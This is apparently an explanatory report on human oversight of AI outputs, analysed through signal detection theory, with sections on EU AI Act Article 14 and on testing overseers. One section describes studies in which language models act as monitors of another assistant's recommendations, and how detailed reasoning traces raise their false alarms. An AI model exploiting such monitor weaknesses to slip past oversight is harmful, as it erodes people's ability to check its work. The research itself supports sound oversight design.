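People may also respond differently to the same error depending on its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. The correct grade was either 8 or 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had set the grade, and others read that an AI had.

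When a grade was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI had set it gave grades that were 22% further from the correct one. When it was too lenient, the source made no significant difference. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were right, so the error was easy to find. The AI label is therefore more likely to have changed their readiness to correct the grade than their ability to see the error, although some may have looked less carefully at an AI's grade. Every grade they were shown was wrong, so the experiment provides no false-alarm rate that could settle the question.

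Whether an AI's errors are false positives or false negatives does not always matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports no evidence that this changed how readily people followed an AI in a simulated medical task. The participants were not medical professionals, and may not have seen one kind of error as worse than the other.

Goulas and colleagues found that younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI grades. This fits the prediction that attitudes to technology affect response bias, but it doesn't measure c. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of medical experience, but their sample was small and nearly half the participants had no such experience.

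These experiments leave several predictions untested. None varied the time available or the effort of reporting while measuring both hits and false alarms. In the two that most clearly separate sensitivity from response bias, Jakob and colleagues studied unfair decisions by people and Benk and Miller used word puzzles, so neither tested unfair AI outputs.

### Language models as overseers

Some organisations now use one language model to check another's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to five such overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The overseer saw customer reviews and accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the restaurant failed to meet a requirement, one of the reviews always revealed it.

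Chen and colleagues varied the "trace", an account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation. The overseer saw either no trace, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough of the requirements, or the same walkthrough with an added claim to have verified one particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, it broke that requirement. A long trace might make the overseer gullible, or it might make the overseer suspicious by providing more claims to check.

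The averages for the five models, from 4,551 judgments in total, point to suspicion. These figures come from the half of the experiment in which the reviews did not show which restaurant they described:

| Trace | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
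| Detailed, with added claim | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

False alarms increased much more for some models than for others. Between no trace and the longest one, they rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen model, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax's and from 37% to 58% for Google's Gemma. The increases were smaller and not statistically reliable for the two frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (22% to 30%) and 4.7 (26% to 37%). Qwen was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (an average of 94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

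Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced Qwen's false alarm rate with the longest trace from 96% to 65%. Without the names, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for false alarms were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. With the names, that reason disappeared, but false alarms in Qwen, MiniMax and Gemma still rose as the trace became more detailed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a detailed trace shifts the criterion (c) and leaves sensitivity (d′) intact. This fits the average results but not Qwen's. The formulas for d′ and c imply that d′ = −2[c + z(F)], where F is the false-alarm rate. Qwen's c fell from −1.29 to −2.05 as its false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, so its d′ must have fallen from about 2.2 to about 0.7, allowing for the usual correction for extreme rates. By then it rejected every bad recommendation and 96% of the good ones, so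 it barely distinguished between them. When the restaurants' names were included, its d′ for the longest trace returned to about 2.0, as expected from a change that improves the evidence.

Even these values are uncertain, because Qwen caught every error with the longest trace, so its d′ there depends heavily on the correction for a perfect hit rate. Tasks with subtler errors that the models sometimes miss would separate sensitivity from response bias more reliably.

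## What follows for designing and regulating oversight?

Suppose two recruiters, Ines and Paul, each catch only 40% of an AI system's faulty recommendations. Judging by their false-alarm rates, only Ines seems to need a training course.

| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 0.9% |
| d′ | 0.5 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| False-alarm rate after lowering the threshold to catch 80% | 63% | 10% |

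Ines can barely tell faulty recommendations from sound ones. If her manager tells her to report more, she can catch 80% of the faulty ones only by also flagging 63% of the sound ones. She needs better information, more training or more time. If these raised her d′ to 2 and her false-alarm rate stayed at its current level, she would catch 89% of the faulty ones.

Paul is good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, but he reports a fault only when he is nearly certain. Perhaps every report requires half an hour of paperwork, or his bonus depends on how fast he fills vacancies. Training would help him little, but different incentives, clearer instructions or a lighter workload might make a difference.

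A warning is a simple remedy, but its effect is easy to misjudge. Suppose the employer warns Ines that the AI often makes mistakes, and her hit rate rises from 40% to 60% while her false-alarm rate rises from 23% to 40%. Her d′ is still 0.5, so she is no better at telling the AI's errors from its correct outputs and is reporting more of both. A manager who counts only the errors she catches would call the warning a success and miss the extra false alarms.

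For someone like Ines, the framework by Gaube and colleagues helps narrow down the remedy. It has three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. Training is useless if she cannot open the system that holds the evidence. A better screen or more time may help her notice it, and feedback on past cases may help her interpret it.

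Gaube and colleagues also list the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the influences on interpretation. In signal detection theory, these costs help set the threshold, so an employer can change it by making reporting less burdensome, without training overseers. A productivity target that rewards quick acceptance of AI outputs leaves overseers less time to look for faults and makes each report more burdensome.

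### Where the threshold should be

Paul's threshold may not be wrong at all. That depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper about testing how well employees work with AI, give the standard formula for the best threshold:

β* = [P(sound) ÷ P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

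The first bracket is the odds that an output is sound before anyone looks at it. The second compares the stakes when an output is sound with the stakes when it is faulty. The result, β*, is a likelihood ratio. An overseer should report an output if the degree of suspicion it raises is more than β* times as probable for a faulty output as for a sound one.

With two equally wide bell curves, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from the midpoint is e raised to the power d′ × c. The best criterion is therefore

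c = ln β* ÷ d′

Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2.12, 1% of the system's outputs are faulty, and correct decisions are assigned no value, so that only the consequences of mistakes count.

| | A miss costs as much as a false alarm | A miss costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| β* | 99 | 1.98 |
| Best c | 2.17 | 0.32 |
| Hit rate | 13% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.06% | 8% |
| Faults caught per 10,000 outputs | 13 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
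| Sound outputs flagged per 10,000 | about 6 | about 830 |

An overseer can overlook 87 of 100 faults without being negligent. If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, a lower threshold would add more false alarms than it prevented misses. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the same person should report about 900 outputs, of which only one in twelve will be faulty. An employer who wants this has to provide staff to handle the reports and must not penalise overseers for false alarms. Paul's threshold lies between the two. With 1% of recommendations faulty, it would be right if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm.

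Better information also changes where the threshold should be. If the overseer's d′ rose from 2.12 to 3, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the hit rate at the best threshold would rise from 13% to 49%, with only about 12 false alarms per 10,000 outputs. An employer who improves the display should therefore reconsider the overseer's instructions, because an overseer who keeps the old threshold may not get the full benefit of the better information.

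The formula does not supply the costs, and the people who bear them may disagree about them. A rejected applicant suffers most of the harm when a recruiter misses an unfair recommendation, while the employer pays for the extra review after a false alarm. An employer who considers only its own costs will tend to prefer a more conservative overseer than applicants would. Regulators therefore have reason to consider the overseer's threshold as well as the overseer's ability.

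### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act says little about the threshold. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to:

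- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the outputs correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

The first and third requirements should mainly raise sensitivity, and the last two give the overseer the power to act. Awareness of automation bias most directly affects the threshold, but only by making the overseer more ready to disagree with the AI. That might help Paul, but it could make matters worse for people who already contradict a good system too often, as the students in Douer and Meyer's experiment did.

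Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The signal detection account adds to this concern because the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, largely controls paperwork, bonuses and workloads. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that deployers must choose overseers with competence, training and authority. But these qualities would not reduce the burden on Paul of reporting a fault.

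Article 14 sets no target rates for misses or false alarms. A single target for every system would make little sense, because the optimal hit rate in the example rose from 13% to 77% when only the severity of a miss changed. The article instead requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider could apply this by stating the expected share of faulty outputs, the relative severity of misses and false alarms, and the resulting hit and false-alarm rates, but Article 14 does not require providers to do so.

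For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article does shift the threshold. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person catches 80% of the wrong identifications and rejects 10% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 96% of the wrong identifications but also reject 19% of the correct ones. The pair has a d′ of about 2.63, compared with 2.12 for one person, and a c of about −0.44, compared with 0.22. The gain in sensitivity shrinks if the same misleading image fools both. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats a second check as disproportionate.

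Article 14 was to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date to 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk under product safety rules follow on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays to technical standards and national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without Article 14 applying to it.

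The standards matter because the Act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The standard on oversight is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and invited comments until 7 October. The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it.

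### Checklists and experiments

Langer and Baum wrote *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* with Veronika Lazar of the German Federal Office for Information Security. They expect future tests of oversight to lie somewhere between simple checklists and experiments (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025).

A checklist might require that the system has a stop button, and that the overseer has had adequate training and has been told that people tend to overtrust AI. An auditor can check these items easily, but meeting them may not show that oversight reduces any risk. The opening warning in the Paderborn experiments would have satisfied the item about overtrust, even though it did not make people more willing to disagree with the AI. Deciding when a checklist is complete is also hard, because it could be extended to cover the overseer's skills or the maximum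 length of a shift.

In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions that needed overriding. Researchers could also compare several designs. Such experiments would provide direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require money and expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, a later book chapter (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2026), also discusses when to update tests.

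Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A company with a stop button, a training certificate and overseers like Ines would pass the checklist without ever facing an experiment. It would be safer to require experiments wherever a miss could do serious harm, and to test a random sample of the companies that pass the checklist.

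Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue in hindsight that its approach was the best possible. Small businesses without a compliance department might also hold back from using AI because they cannot tell what the law requires.

### Could d′ and c serve as test measures?

d′ and c are obvious measures for experiments on oversight. A test that scored only hits would reward overseers for suspecting everything. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that people also lose credit for "correcting" what was right. Their results come from simulations, so the paper is more a guide to test design than evidence about overseers. The institute they work for is also developing a commercial test.

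Rare faults make both measures unstable. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, ten of them faulty, and her true hit and false-alarm rates are 80% and 10%. In about 97% of such tests, she would catch at least six of the faults. With six hits, her estimated d′ would be about 1.5 and her c about 0.52. With ten hits, after the usual correction for a perfect score, her d′ would be about 3.0 and her c about −0.21. The same person could look mediocre and conservative in one test and excellent and liberal in the next. Pooling twenty overseers' results would give a usable average for a workplace, but it would not show which of them needed help.

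Testers can plant additional faults, but this may change the behaviour they want to measure. If half the outputs in the test are faulty, an overseer with a d′ of 2.12 who weighs misses and false alarms equally should set c at 0 and catch 86% of the faults. At work, where 1% are faulty, she should raise c to 2.17 and catch 13%. Her ability is the same in both places, but a regulator who used the test's hit rate to predict the share of faults she would catch at work would greatly overestimate it.

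In theory d′ carries over better because it does not depend on the base rate, but overseers' attention may lapse when faults are rare. Testers could instead plant a few faults unannounced during normal work, but they would need many hours of monitoring and a reliable way to withdraw any planted fault that an overseer let through.

Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. When Peh and colleagues instructed a language model to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test. They now use code to insert the kinds of errors that are common in machine-written summaries. But when the model had the source as well as the draft, it corrected every error in all 15 simulated runs. A test built on such errors may show only whether the overseer thought to ask an AI to check.

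Many outputs don't divide neatly into faulty and sound. If an applicant deserves a score of 66, a score of 64 is hardly a fault, while a score of 30 clearly is. Someone has to draw the line, and moving it changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. When testing whether people can detect unfair outputs, testers also have to decide which standard of fairness applies. d′ also counts a trivial miss the same as a dangerous one. Peh and colleagues account for severity by capping a candidate's result after a serious failure. A test of oversight could similarly report misses of dangerous faults separately.

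The two measures are therefore most useful for comparing designs on the same task with the same known faults, such as a screen that shows selection rates for men and women against one that doesn't. They are much less useful for setting a pass mark. A minimum d′ wouldn't ensure that the threshold suits the stakes, and a required c would make sense only for a particular base rate and a particular weighting of misses against false alarms.

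### What the two numbers leave out

Even a perfect measurement of d′ and c would cover only part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then watch what happens. Signal detection theory describes the monitoring and the decision to report, but not how well an overseer judges the severity of a fault or chooses a remedy.

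In Langer, Baum and Schlicker's hospital example, an AI checks brain scans for bleeding. A radiologist who notices a false negative still has to recognise the danger to the patient, override the output and change the report. If she notices 80% of the faults but corrects only three quarters of those in time, she fixes 60% of all faults. A d′ calculated from her reports would not distinguish the faults she missed from those she noticed but didn't correct in time. In the framework, successful intervention depends on whether the overseer is able to act, as in the conditions by Sterz and colleagues, and on whether a suitable action is feasible.

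Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three ways for oversight to reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The person has to understand the situation quickly enough to take control safely, but d′ and c don't measure speed. The next is error detection, which d′ and c describe best. The most demanding is synergy, in which person and AI together do better than either alone. False alarms matter for synergy, but so does the quality of whatever replaces the rejected output, since a doctor may rightly reject an AI's diagnosis and then make a worse one.

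Much oversight also takes place away from individual outputs. In the hospital, the radiologist works in what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer. Developers who watch for trends work in the systemic layer, and officers who enforce laws and contracts work in the compliance layer. If a radiologist's reports lead the hospital to stop using the AI for a group of patients it often misdiagnoses, she may prevent more harm than a colleague who has a higher hit rate but whose reports nobody reads.

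The framework comes with a template for recording who monitors what, who may intervene and how the layers communicate. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility might become diffuse because two people were formally in charge of oversight. Tests of each person alone could have shown excellent values of d′ and still missed the risk that each would leave the checking to the other at work.
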